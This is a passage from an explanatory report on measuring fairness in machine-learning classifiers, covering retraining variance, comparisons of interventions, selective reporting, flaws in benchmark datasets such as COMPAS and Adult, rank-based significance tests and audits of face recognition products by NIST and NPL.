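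In the same study, 65 models judged from photographs of faces whether each person was a man or a woman. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%. Accuracy for Asian people varied by 3.24 points, and for older Asian people it ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those last two figures match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the whole range may amount to five answers. The models did treat those people differently, since all 65 saw the same test photographs, but a ten-point range on such a small group is weak evidence of how much they would differ on older Asian people in general.

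### Predictions that depend on the training sample

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked at how retraining affects predictions for individuals. They split each dataset into training and test sets ten times. For each split, they drew 101 new training sets by sampling with replacement from the original training set, and trained a classifier on each. They ran all 101 classifiers on the same test set.

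If B₁ of the B classifiers call a person positive and B₀ call that person negative, the person's self-consistency is:

1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency is the chance that two of the classifiers, picked at random, agree about a person. If all 101 agree, it is 100%. If they split 81 to 20, it is 1 − 3,240/10,100, or 68%. If they split 51 to 50, it is just under 50%, and the prediction for that person is effectively a coin toss. High self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since all 101 classifiers can make the same mistake.

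On the COMPAS court data, with random forest classifiers, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 70%, and nearly a quarter had one of about 50%. The pattern was almost the same for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, the 1994 census data on income, most people had a self-consistency above 90%, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then had the classifiers vote, and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 75%. In a second version, each vote was itself the majority vote of many classifiers. They concluded that most common benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for this variation, even without a fairness intervention. The table gives three of their results, in percentage points.

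| Data and gap | Average of single classifiers | Vote | Vote of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, FPR, white and non-white | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult, FNR, men and women | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, FNR, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Voting didn't consistently reduce the gaps. The COMPAS and mortgage gaps were already small in the first column, because they were averaged over about a thousand classifiers and gaps that favor opposite groups cancel out. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions, one of which is Adult. Their finding is a good argument against judging a method on one model. But a court that trains a single classifier doesn't get the average, so the finding offers no assurance about that court's model.

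### Do the gaps really disappear?

The voting results, including the gaps in the table, leave out the people for whom the classifiers made no prediction, though somebody still has to decide their cases. With random forests, they would be almost half of the COMPAS defendants. On Adult, the error rate was close to 40% for the people left out of the simple vote, compared with 8% for the rest.

The denominators are also a problem. Cooper and colleagues define the FPR in the usual way, as a share of truly negative people. But *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's dissertation, lists a COMPAS classifier with an FPR of 19.1%, an FNR of 19.0% and an overall error rate of 38.1%. Under the usual definitions, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the FPR and the FNR, so it must lie between them. Here it is their sum, as it would be if both kinds of error were divided by the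 total number of people tested. The other classifiers listed follow the same pattern, overall and within each racial group.

If the COMPAS figures in the table also use the whole group as the denominator, the true FPR gap is several times as large. The average FPRs were 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, a gap of 2.1 points. In Chouldechova's data, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. Dividing by those shares gives FPRs of about 30% and 21%, a gap of roughly 9 points. This is an approximation, since not all the non-white defendants are Black. On Adult, the correction could change which sex has the higher FNR, because a smaller share of women than men are high earners.

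Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) also found gaps that persist across retraining. In *FFB*, they trained ordinary classifiers ten times on each of several datasets, with a new split and seed each time. On COMPAS, the gap in the true positive rate between racial groups averaged 20 points with a standard deviation of 4, so it can't be an accident of the split or the seed. On Adult, the gap between men and women averaged 8 points with a standard deviation of 3. On German Credit, the gap was under 3 points with a standard deviation of nearly 2, which is too small and unstable to be much use for ranking methods. Cooper and colleagues are therefore right that some reported gaps are noise, but their claim about most benchmarks needs to be rechecked with the usual FPR and FNR.

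### Comparing interventions on equal terms

*FFB* mainly compares fairness interventions that change how a classifier learns. Earlier papers were hard to compare because they prepared the data differently, and the accuracy they reported on Adult differed by as much as 17 points. Han and colleagues prepared the data the same way for every method and ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the group, gave the best overall balance, but it did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions, and rewards the classifier when the second model is wrong. Its results were so scattered that Han and colleagues found it hard to control.

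*FFB* doesn't test the simplest alternative, training an ordinary classifier and then choosing a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed this kind of adjustment in 2016, and many later papers reported improving on it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested those claims and found two ways earlier comparisons had been unfair.

Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with a gap of 5 points, while adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary classifier gives 78% accuracy and no gap. The new method is more accurate, but only it was allowed a gap. A fair comparison would set the ordinary classifier's thresholds to give the highest accuracy with a gap of at most 5 points. The new method may also have produced better scores before any thresholds were applied. To check this, Cruz and Hardt choose the thresholds that make the new method as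 accurate as possible, ignoring the gap, which they call "unprocessing". This shows how accurate each method's scores are without any fairness constraint, so all the methods can be compared on the same terms.

They trained about 11,000 models in all. On each of five census tasks, they tried 20 methods with 50 random choices of hyperparameters each, counting each pairing of an intervention with a type of classifier as one method. For each task, they picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores on a validation set, which is data kept separate from training and testing. Then they adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes. At every gap size, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on the task, within the margin of error, so the more complicated methods no longer showed the advantages claimed for them.

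The other methods may still be useful, since on three of the five tasks the model with the best scores came from a fairness intervention. Cruz and Hardt mention computing time as a possible reason, because one of the interventions took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary classifier. Giving each method the same number of attempts therefore doesn't always give it the same amount of computing time.

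They used a single split for each task. That would be a serious weakness with German Credit, but it matters less here because each census test set had over 100,000 records. They did not test images or text. Separate thresholds also require the user to know each person's group at the time of the decision, and that information may be unavailable or illegal to use. In those cases, an intervention during training may still be the better choice.

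More recent work supports the point about tuning. Ganesh and Cheng (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found that most interventions perform about equally well when each has its own hyperparameters, but that a single setting shared by all of them can make the comparison unfair by favoring some over others. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) extends this approach to image models, reporting a separate hyperparameter search for each method on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. It finds that even the choice of optimizer, the routine that adjusts a model's weights, consistently affects the balance between fairness and accuracy.

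### How extra attempts shrink a gap

An unequal tuning budget can make one method look better than an equally good one. Suppose a method produces gaps between groups that average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points between attempts. A developer who trains it once will report a gap of 5 points on average, while one who trains it several times and reports only the smallest gap will report a lower average.

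| Attempts | Average of the smallest gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 0.5 points |

If a researcher tries a new method 50 times and the old method once, the new method will seem 4.5 points better even if the two are identical.

Choosing the best of 50 attempts isn't wrong in itself, since some of the trained models may really have smaller gaps. But others will only appear to, because of which people happened to be in the test set. The developer can tell these apart by choosing the model on validation data and then reporting its gap on a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

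### Selective reporting

A developer can also alter the reported gap without changing the classifier. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which a researcher lists every reasonable choice in a study, runs all the combinations and looks at the whole range of results. The paper applies this method to a classifier that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance.

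In their first study, they varied nine choices about building the classifier, including whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to divide people into age bands and where to set the threshold. Each choice had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. A developer would normally make many of these choices out of habit.

The second study kept the classifier fixed and varied only the evaluation. The evaluator could compare every racial group separately or combine all minorities into one group, could keep or drop small groups, and could test on any of seven populations, such as everyone, residents of Los Angeles only, or everyone except non-citizens. These choices give 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions, and Simson and colleagues found that a single model's fairness score could vary enormously among them.

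Suppose the false positive rate (FPR) is 20% for the majority and 10%, 20% and 30% for three minorities, each with the same number of truly negative people. If the evaluator compares all four groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 20 percentage points. If the evaluator combines the minorities, their FPR is 20% and the gap is zero. Either choice can be defended, since small groups give unreliable rates. A vendor who tries both and publishes only the second reports accurate numbers, but the buyer will think the classifier has the same FPR for every group.

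Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", after the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant p-value. Vendors can also pick the most flattering measure. Friedler and colleagues found that many fairness measures rise and fall together, and suggested that error rates by class and one measure of selection rates are enough for most purposes. A standard set like this would give vendors fewer measures to choose from. Vendors could also exploit the order of the training data. Ganesh and colleagues could shrink or widen the gap by rearranging the data for one last epoch, with little effect on overall performance.

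The obvious remedy is for the evaluator to record the choices before seeing any results, in a dated document that can't be altered later. If there is no good reason to prefer one option, the evaluator can commit to running all of them and reporting the range. Neither measure is foolproof, because a developer may have run the analysis privately before writing the plan, and somebody has to decide which options are reasonable enough to include. An outside evaluator who keeps the test data secret until the developer has submitted a final model gives better protection.

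### A protocol for comparing training methods

A researcher who wants to show that one method produces smaller gaps than another can combine these lessons as follows.

1. Write down the groups, error rates, data preparation, range of hyperparameters and rule for choosing a model before training anything.
2. Make at least 20 random splits into training, validation and test sets, and use the same splits for every method. In a small dataset, check that each test set has enough truly positive and truly negative people from every group.
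3. Give every method, including the ordinary classifier, the same tuning budget on each split. State the budget both in attempts and in computing time. Let each method have its own best settings, and choose them on the validation set.
4. Train the chosen version with several seeds on each split, then compare the methods at matched operating points.
5. Publish the error rates of every group for every split and seed, including runs that failed. A chart of all the gaps is more informative than their average, because two methods with the same average can carry very different risks of a bad result.
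6. Compare the methods split by split.

The last step works like a paired test of two classifiers on the same people, because some splits are harder than others for every method. The table shows the FPR gaps of two hypothetical methods, H and K, averaged over the seeds within each split.

| Split | Gap with H | Gap with K | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 9 points | 8 points | 1 point |
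| 3 | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 9 points | 8 points | 1 point |

K has a smaller gap than H on every split, by an average of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1. The two methods look much alike if the researcher ignores the pairing, because the gaps range from 4 to 12 points with H and from 2 to 9 with K.

The usual 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero. But the interval is too narrow because it treats the five splits as independent samples, when they all come from the same dataset. If each training set contains two thirds of the people, any two training sets will share about two thirds of their members, and any two test sets will share about a third.

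A standard correction accounts for this overlap. The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the differences multiplied by √(1/k), where k is the number of splits. The corrected version multiplies it by √(1/k + n_test/n_train), where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With five splits and half as many people in the test set as in the training set, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.84 points. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points and includes zero, so the researcher can't yet say that K is better.

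With 100 splits and the same average and standard deviation, the corrected interval would be 0.6 to 3.4 points. Further splits would hardly narrow it, because the second term under the square root doesn't depend on the number of splits. Extra seeds don't help either, since they retrain the classifier on the same people. To reduce the remaining uncertainty, the researcher needs data on more people.

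## What tests on several datasets show about single benchmarks

Adding people from the same source would make a comparison of two methods more precise, but only for that source. A method that produces smaller gaps between groups on American income data may not do so on hospital records. Researchers can find out only by repeating the comparison on other datasets, but for years they kept using the same three.

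### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness from conferences and workshops held between 2014 and June 2021 and counted 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper's 2024 dissertation, calls Adult, COMPAS and German Credit a de facto benchmark. Researchers still use them. *Exploring Equality* (2025), for example, studies its training methods on COMPAS.

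The sizes and labels in the table come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) and from Fabris and colleagues.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | US Current Population Survey, March 1994 | Court and jail records of defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 | Loans from a bank in southern Germany, 1973 to 1975 |
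| People | 48,842 | 7,214 | 1,000 |
| Label | Income above $50,000 | Booked into jail for a new offense within two years | Repaid the loan on schedule |
| Share with that label | 25% | 45% | 70% |

Some groups in these datasets are very small. In Adult, 86% of the people with complete records are white. The other 6,319 fall into four racial categories, which researchers usually merge into one. German Credit has 190 people aged 25 or under. About 80 of them failed to repay, so a test set with a fifth of the data would have about 16 of those 80. *Exploring Equality* compares only Black and white defendants because the other racial groups in COMPAS are too small. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) set aside a fifth of the COMPAS defendants for testing, and those 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American.

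### Errors in the files

Adult comes from the best source of the three datasets, since trained interviewers collected the data and people reported their own race and sex. But about 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in surveys, and few institutions need to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000.

A more basic fault in German Credit is that it stores sex and marital status in a single variable. The original documentation assigned each code to one sex, but single men share a code with women who are married, divorced or separated, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset. Nobody can tell from the file which borrowers with that code are women. The usual figure of 31% women, which the previous section used, counts everyone with that code as a woman.

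Fabris and colleagues found that researchers kept comparing men and women in German Credit after the correction came out. Even the survey by Le Quy and colleagues reports bad-risk rates of 35.2% for women and 27.7% for men, although the two groups it compares don't correspond to women and men. The data also cover only people the bank had already given a loan, and whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans, so neither the base rate nor the positive predictive value (PPV) would apply to the bank's actual applicants.

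The news organization ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data for a 2016 investigation. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the file that most researchers use. ProPublica kept defendants who were not rearrested only if the records followed them for two years, but it kept rearrested defendants however short their follow-up was.

Suppose a dataset has two years of records for 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom were rearrested, and shorter records for another 200, 60 of whom were rearrested. The two-year rearrest rate is 40%. ProPublica's rule would add the 60 and leave out the other 140, which gives 460 out of 1,060, or 43%. For an existing classifier, this mistake makes the base rate and the positive predictive value (PPV) too high but doesn't affect the false positive rate (FPR).

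### Why COMPAS can't stand for court decisions

Even a corrected file would not show how a classifier would perform in court. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a team that included criminal justice researchers, went through the problems one variable at a time in *It's COMPASlicated*.

The most serious problem is that the label records arrests, and police arrest some groups more readily than others. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses a defendant's neighborhood. The model will correctly predict more arrests in a heavily policed area, but this will wrongly suggest that the people there commit more crime.

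This can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom reoffend, and a classifier has an FPR of 20% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in both. Police rearrest 240 of the reoffenders in the first group and 120 in the second, regardless of their scores.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 700 | 700 |
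| Reoffended without arrest | 60 | 180 |
| Recorded as negative | 760 | 880 |
| Recorded as negative but flagged | 176 | 248 |
| FPR in the records | 23% | 28% |

An evaluator would conclude that the classifier is harsher on the lightly policed group, even though its true error rates are equal across groups. Errors in real labels may also depend on the score, and then the apparent gap could go in either direction.

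The other variables have related faults. Officers often record race themselves, and Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers' entries were inconsistent for everyone except people they recorded as Black. Criminal history depends on past policing. A former public defender in New Orleans recalled that three arrests suggested real trouble in a white man's record but meant little in a Black man's, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. Outcomes are also missing for defendants kept in jail, because they could not be rearrested.

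A risk score is also only one step in a decision. Judges often ignore it, and jurisdictions set their own thresholds. Across tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for people labeled "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42%. Researchers who don't know the setting can even mistake the bad outcome for the good one. One member of the team had reviewed several papers that treated "high risk" as the result a defendant would want, because it was the positive label in the dataset.

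Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a general example for new fairness methods and suggest a well-designed simulation instead. They blame its use partly on peer review, because authors may have less than a week to answer reviewers who want another experiment, and a free dataset with demographic labels is the easiest choice.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these criticisms but still uses COMPAS, because its method improves on an earlier one that was tested on the same data. This is a fair reason, since the data is good enough to check whether a new algorithm works as intended, but it doesn't support claims about defendants.

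### How the $50,000 cut-off shapes results on Adult

The public version of Adult records only whether each person earned more than $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to the census survey it came from, which has the actual incomes, and rebuilt the dataset so that they could change the income cut-off. Their version has 49,531 people, slightly more than the original, because they couldn't reproduce one of the original's filters.

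In 1994, 76% of Americans with an income earned less than $50,000, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A classifier that predicted a low income for everybody would therefore be about 76% accurate overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women. Ordinary logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. It improves on the first classifier by about 9 points overall but only 3 or 4 points for Black people and women, even though its higher accuracy for these two groups makes it seem to work best for them.

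Ding and colleagues then moved the cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000, training a new classifier and applying three fairness interventions each time. Equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With one intervention, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had incomes above the cut-off that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods. The standard file records only whether income exceeds $50,000, so a researcher using it alone would have seen results at just that cut-off, where fairness seemed to require an unusually small loss of accuracy.

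### Results by state and year

Ding and colleagues created Folktables to replace Adult. It is a set of prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, which people are legally required to answer. The tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, still lives at last year's address, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The 2018 data includes between 620,937 and 3,236,107 people per task. Each task has 255 files, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years.

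Classifiers for the income task were trained and tested in each state. One intervention, which re-encodes the data before training, reduced the gap in selection rates by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Setting a different threshold for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A researcher with data from a single state could have reported either the larger or the smaller effect of each intervention, depending on the state.

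When Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on data from one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and the gap in selection rates between groups could go up or down. A classifier adjusted to have equal selection rates in its home state could have unequal rates elsewhere. They focused on selection rates but report similar results for other tasks and fairness measures.

The year the data came from mattered less than the place. A classifier trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year through 2018, while its gap in selection rates between demographic groups stayed almost the same. This is encouraging for anyone relying on a test that is a few years old, but the result covers only four years of one survey.

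Ding and colleagues also compared data from 1994 and 2018. On the older data, the classifier correctly identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. On the newer data, with over 30 times as many people, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. They conclude that larger and more recent datasets don't necessarily reduce such gaps. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Only 63% of people in the 2018 data earned less than $50,000, so the cut-off no longer picked out the same kind of earner. Their experiments had already shown how much the cut-off matters.

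### Rankings on 44 datasets

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled FairGround, a much larger collection of 44 datasets that range in size from 118 records to 3.2 million. Many of the datasets record several attributes, such as sex and age, and the team calls each combination of a dataset and the attributes under test a scenario. They ran seven fairness interventions and ordinary logistic regression on 136 scenarios, with five splits and seeds each, which produced 5,440 models.

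No intervention was consistently best. Three tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and one of the three sometimes failed to produce a usable classifier. Many interventions changed the scores by no more than 0.01. The team then tried to use a dataset's properties to predict how well each intervention would work. How easily a model could guess people's group from their other characteristics mattered for every intervention. Differences in base rates were very important for some interventions and hardly mattered for others.

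On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven interventions never came first on either of two fairness measures. Across all 44 datasets, each of the seven came first at least once on equalized odds. Part of the difference is because an intervention has more chances to come first on 44 datasets than on three. Still, a researcher who used only the three popular datasets might have discarded methods that work well on others.

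Few researchers can run everything on 44 datasets, so FairGround includes smaller selections. The selection method works as follows:

1. For each scenario, record how much each intervention changed accuracy and fairness compared with ordinary logistic regression.
2. Calculate how closely these changes agree between every pair of scenarios, using rank correlation.
3. Start with the scenario that agrees least with all the others.
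4. Keep adding the scenario that agrees least with those already chosen. Stop at five, or when the average correlation is no longer negative.

The second stopping rule produces 22 scenarios. They are a hard test, so they are useful for finding where a method fails, but less useful for estimating how often it works, because the selection favors unusual cases.

The number 44 also makes the collection look more varied than it is. It includes ten versions of Folktables tasks, four of German Credit, four of a Portuguese bank's marketing data and three of COMPAS. Counting each source once leaves 22, three of which are simulated. The 22 scenarios in the diverse selection come from 12 sources. Nearly 60% of the datasets are American. Simson and colleagues also merged the groups in each dataset into a majority and a minority to suit all seven interventions. The rankings therefore don't show how the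 methods treat smaller groups.

### One method in eight evaluations

Narla instead tested a single intervention, the Fairlearn library's version of Hardt and colleagues' threshold adjustment, in eight evaluations. Narla applied it once to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for one type of classifier, gradient boosting, before and after each adjustment.

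| Evaluation | Groups | Gap in selection rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100.0 → 65.9 |
| Folktables income | Race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school | Race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, FairGround version | Race | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
| Student grades in math | Sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| Medical survey | Race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
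| Lending Club loans | Income | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm business loans | Business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 |

The adjustment worked very well on the law school data but made both gaps larger on the farm loans. Narla also tested logistic regression in every evaluation and random forests in five, for a total of 21 combinations of classifier and evaluation. The gap in selection rates shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 points, and grew in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. Narla concludes that the adjustment helps when the original gap is large and can do harm when it is small.

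The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. The four combinations with small gaps come from only two datasets, and in one of the three that got worse, the gap grew by only 0.1 points. A gap that starts near zero also has little room to fall. For the farm loans, the original classifier predicted default for about 2% of businesses, and the adjusted one did so for 16% to 19%. Such a change in operating point can widen a gap by itself.

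On the Lending Club data, the adjustment made prediction rates roughly equal across income groups, but it also made the classifier predict too many defaults. Before the adjustment, the classifier predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income quarter, and 2.8 times as often in the lowest quarter as in the highest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

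The failures among the large gaps were mostly due to how the gaps were measured. In COMPAS, the seven Asian defendants and the one Native American defendant determined the highest or lowest rate in every comparison. The adjustment seemed to increase the gap in selection rates for two of the three classifiers when those eight people were included, but it reduced the gap for all three when they were left out. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records in COMPAS and Folktables raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14. The remaining failure, a random forest, became a success when Narla chose its thresholds on data that had not been used to train it.

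Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school file, so the eight use seven independent sources. Counting the law school data once changes the original tally to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

### Comparing two classifiers across datasets

Averaging the gaps over all the datasets can mislead, because a one-point gap may not mean the same thing on different tasks, and a single extreme result can determine the outcome. In 2006 the computer scientist Janez Demšar recommended tests based on ranks instead. For two classifiers, the usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

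The table shows invented FNR gaps for two classifiers, L and M, trained and tested on six unrelated datasets at matched operating points.

| Dataset | Gap with L | Gap with M | L minus M | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income survey | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Bail records | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Loan repayments | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| School results | 11 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Job applications | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
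| Hospital readmissions | 4 | 10 | −6 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | |

The evaluator ranks the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks for each classifier's wins. M's ranks add up to 15 and L's to 6. If neither classifier were better in general, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, which gives 2⁶, or 64, equally likely patterns of wins. In 28 of the 64, the split is at least as uneven as 15 to 6, so the p-value is 44%. This is very weak evidence that M is better in general, even though it won five out of six comparisons.

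In a two-sided sign test on six datasets, the difference between two classifiers is significant at the 5% level only if one of them wins on all six, which gives a p-value of 2 in 64, or 3%. With five datasets, winning on all of them gives 2 in 32, or 6%. A study that uses only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit therefore can't reach significance with this test, whatever its results.

For three or more classifiers, the evaluator can use the Friedman test. It ranks the classifiers on each dataset, with 1 for the smallest gap, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With N datasets, k classifiers and average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the test statistic is:

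12N ÷ [k(k + 1)] × [R₁² + … + Rₖ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

If three classifiers have average ranks of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on six datasets, the statistic is 3, below the 7 needed for significance at the 5% level. A significant result shows only that the classifiers are not all alike, so the evaluator has to compare them in pairs, with a correction for the number of pairs.

Both tests treat the gap on each dataset as if it were known exactly. If the gap on the bail records is computed from 30 people, its sign may be due to chance, as it was with the eight defendants in COMPAS. The evaluator should therefore check each gap's confidence interval before ranking anything, and drop or merge groups by a rule set in advance.

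A classifier that does significantly better across several datasets can still do worse on one of them. In the table, M's gap is 1.5 points smaller than L's on average but 6 points larger on the hospital data. A hospital that saw only the averages would choose the wrong classifier. The evaluator should publish the result for every dataset and look for a reason when one of them reverses the average result.

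### Why slices of one survey are not independent

Folktables makes it easy to test a method on 50 states, but all 50 files come from the same questionnaire, with the same label and variables. A method that happens to suit that questionnaire may win in every state, giving the comparison a very small p-value, and still lose on bail records.

If M beats L on three unrelated datasets, the p-value is 2 in 8, or 25%. If the evaluator splits one of those datasets by state into five parts and M wins in each, M has seven wins and the p-value falls to 2 in 128, or 1.6%. The split shows that M's advantage on that dataset holds in five states, which is useful, but the evaluator still has only three kinds of data. It is better to average the results within each original dataset and then run the test on the averages.

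Tasks from one survey can overlap even more than data from different states, because the same people appear in several tasks. Cruz and Hardt's finding about threshold adjustment came from five Folktables tasks, so it is very reliable for that survey but may not hold for medical records.

### When one local dataset is better than ten public ones

A hospital buying a classifier has a simpler problem than a researcher, because it only needs to know which classifier has the smaller gap among its own patients. If L and M were finished products and the last row of the table came from that hospital, the hospital should prefer L, no matter how many other datasets favor M. Ding and colleagues' results support this, since neither accuracy nor gaps carried over reliably from one state to another, even with an identical questionnaire.

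But the local dataset has to be large enough. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing an FNR of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 people with the disease in each group. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 13,600 patients from each group. It needs fewer if it compares two products on the same patients, but a small clinic will probably have to pool records with similar clinics.

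Local labels can also be as flawed as those in COMPAS. A bank has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, and a police force's arrest records reflect where it patrols. Testing on ten public datasets wouldn't fix the local labels, but it can help a buyer decide which products to test locally and point to possible failures that the local dataset is too small to reveal.

How many datasets an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim.

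| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One training method usually produces smaller gaps than another | Many independent sources, with the result for each |
| A method helps most when the original gap is large | Several independent sources with large gaps and several with small ones |
| A method can make a gap larger | One dataset on which the increase is clearly more than chance |
| A product has a smaller FNR gap than its rival at one hospital | One recent dataset from that hospital, with reliable labels and enough ill patients in each group |
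| A product has a smaller FNR gap than its rival at hospitals in general | Data from many hospitals that differ in size, location and patients |

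## What tests of face recognition products show

A police force that buys face recognition software usually can't see the training data or change the model, so it can only run the software and count the errors. Finished products are simpler to compare than training methods because a tester can put the same photographs through every product.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was the first comparison of this kind to get wide attention. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ to classify each face as male or female. The products misclassified about 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women and under 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

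In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions on the same photographs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had rates of 31% and 22.5%. Publicity probably pushed the first three companies to improve, at least on photographs they knew about. Both studies tested how well software guesses someone's sex, which is a different task from recognizing a face, so neither shows how often police software picks out the wrong person.

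### NIST's tests of many products

The US standards agency NIST tests face matching software that developers submit, using photographs the developers never see. Its 2019 report covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used over 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots.

False positive rates differed between groups much more than false negative rates, which usually differed by less than a factor of three. With many algorithms, photographs of two different people were 10 to 100 times as likely to match in the group with the highest false positive rate as in the group with the lowest. False positive rates were high for West African, East African and East Asian people and low for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives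 than men. A few of the most accurate algorithms had very small differences between groups.

NIST has millions of photographs, so it can measure error rates far too low for a small study to detect. The products in the 2019 report are now out of date, but NIST still tests new ones and publishes results by group for each. Most of its photographs are portraits taken by an official with a decent camera, so the results are a better guide to passport checks than to searches with a blurry still from a shop's security camera.

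### Four products and one group of people

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has run smaller tests that are closer to police work. In summer 2022 it recruited about 400 people from agencies that supply film extras and the police cadets. Staff photographed them indoors and outdoors, and the participants also took selfies. They then walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each.

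NPL has used this material to test four products. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) covers NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (NPL, 2025) covers Cognitec's software, which searches the Police National Database. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (NPL, 2025) covers a product meant for a new Home Office service. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (NPL, 2026) covers the software that Essex Police use on camera vans. The NEC report lists 405 participants and the other three list 401, including 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 White women and 86 White men.

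In each test, the software compared a participant's face with about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. NPL ran the searches with and without the participant's own photograph in the database, which gives two rates:

- **True positive identification rate (TPIR):** the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. It equals 100% minus the false negative rate.
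- **False positive identification rate (FPIR):** the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody with a score above the threshold.

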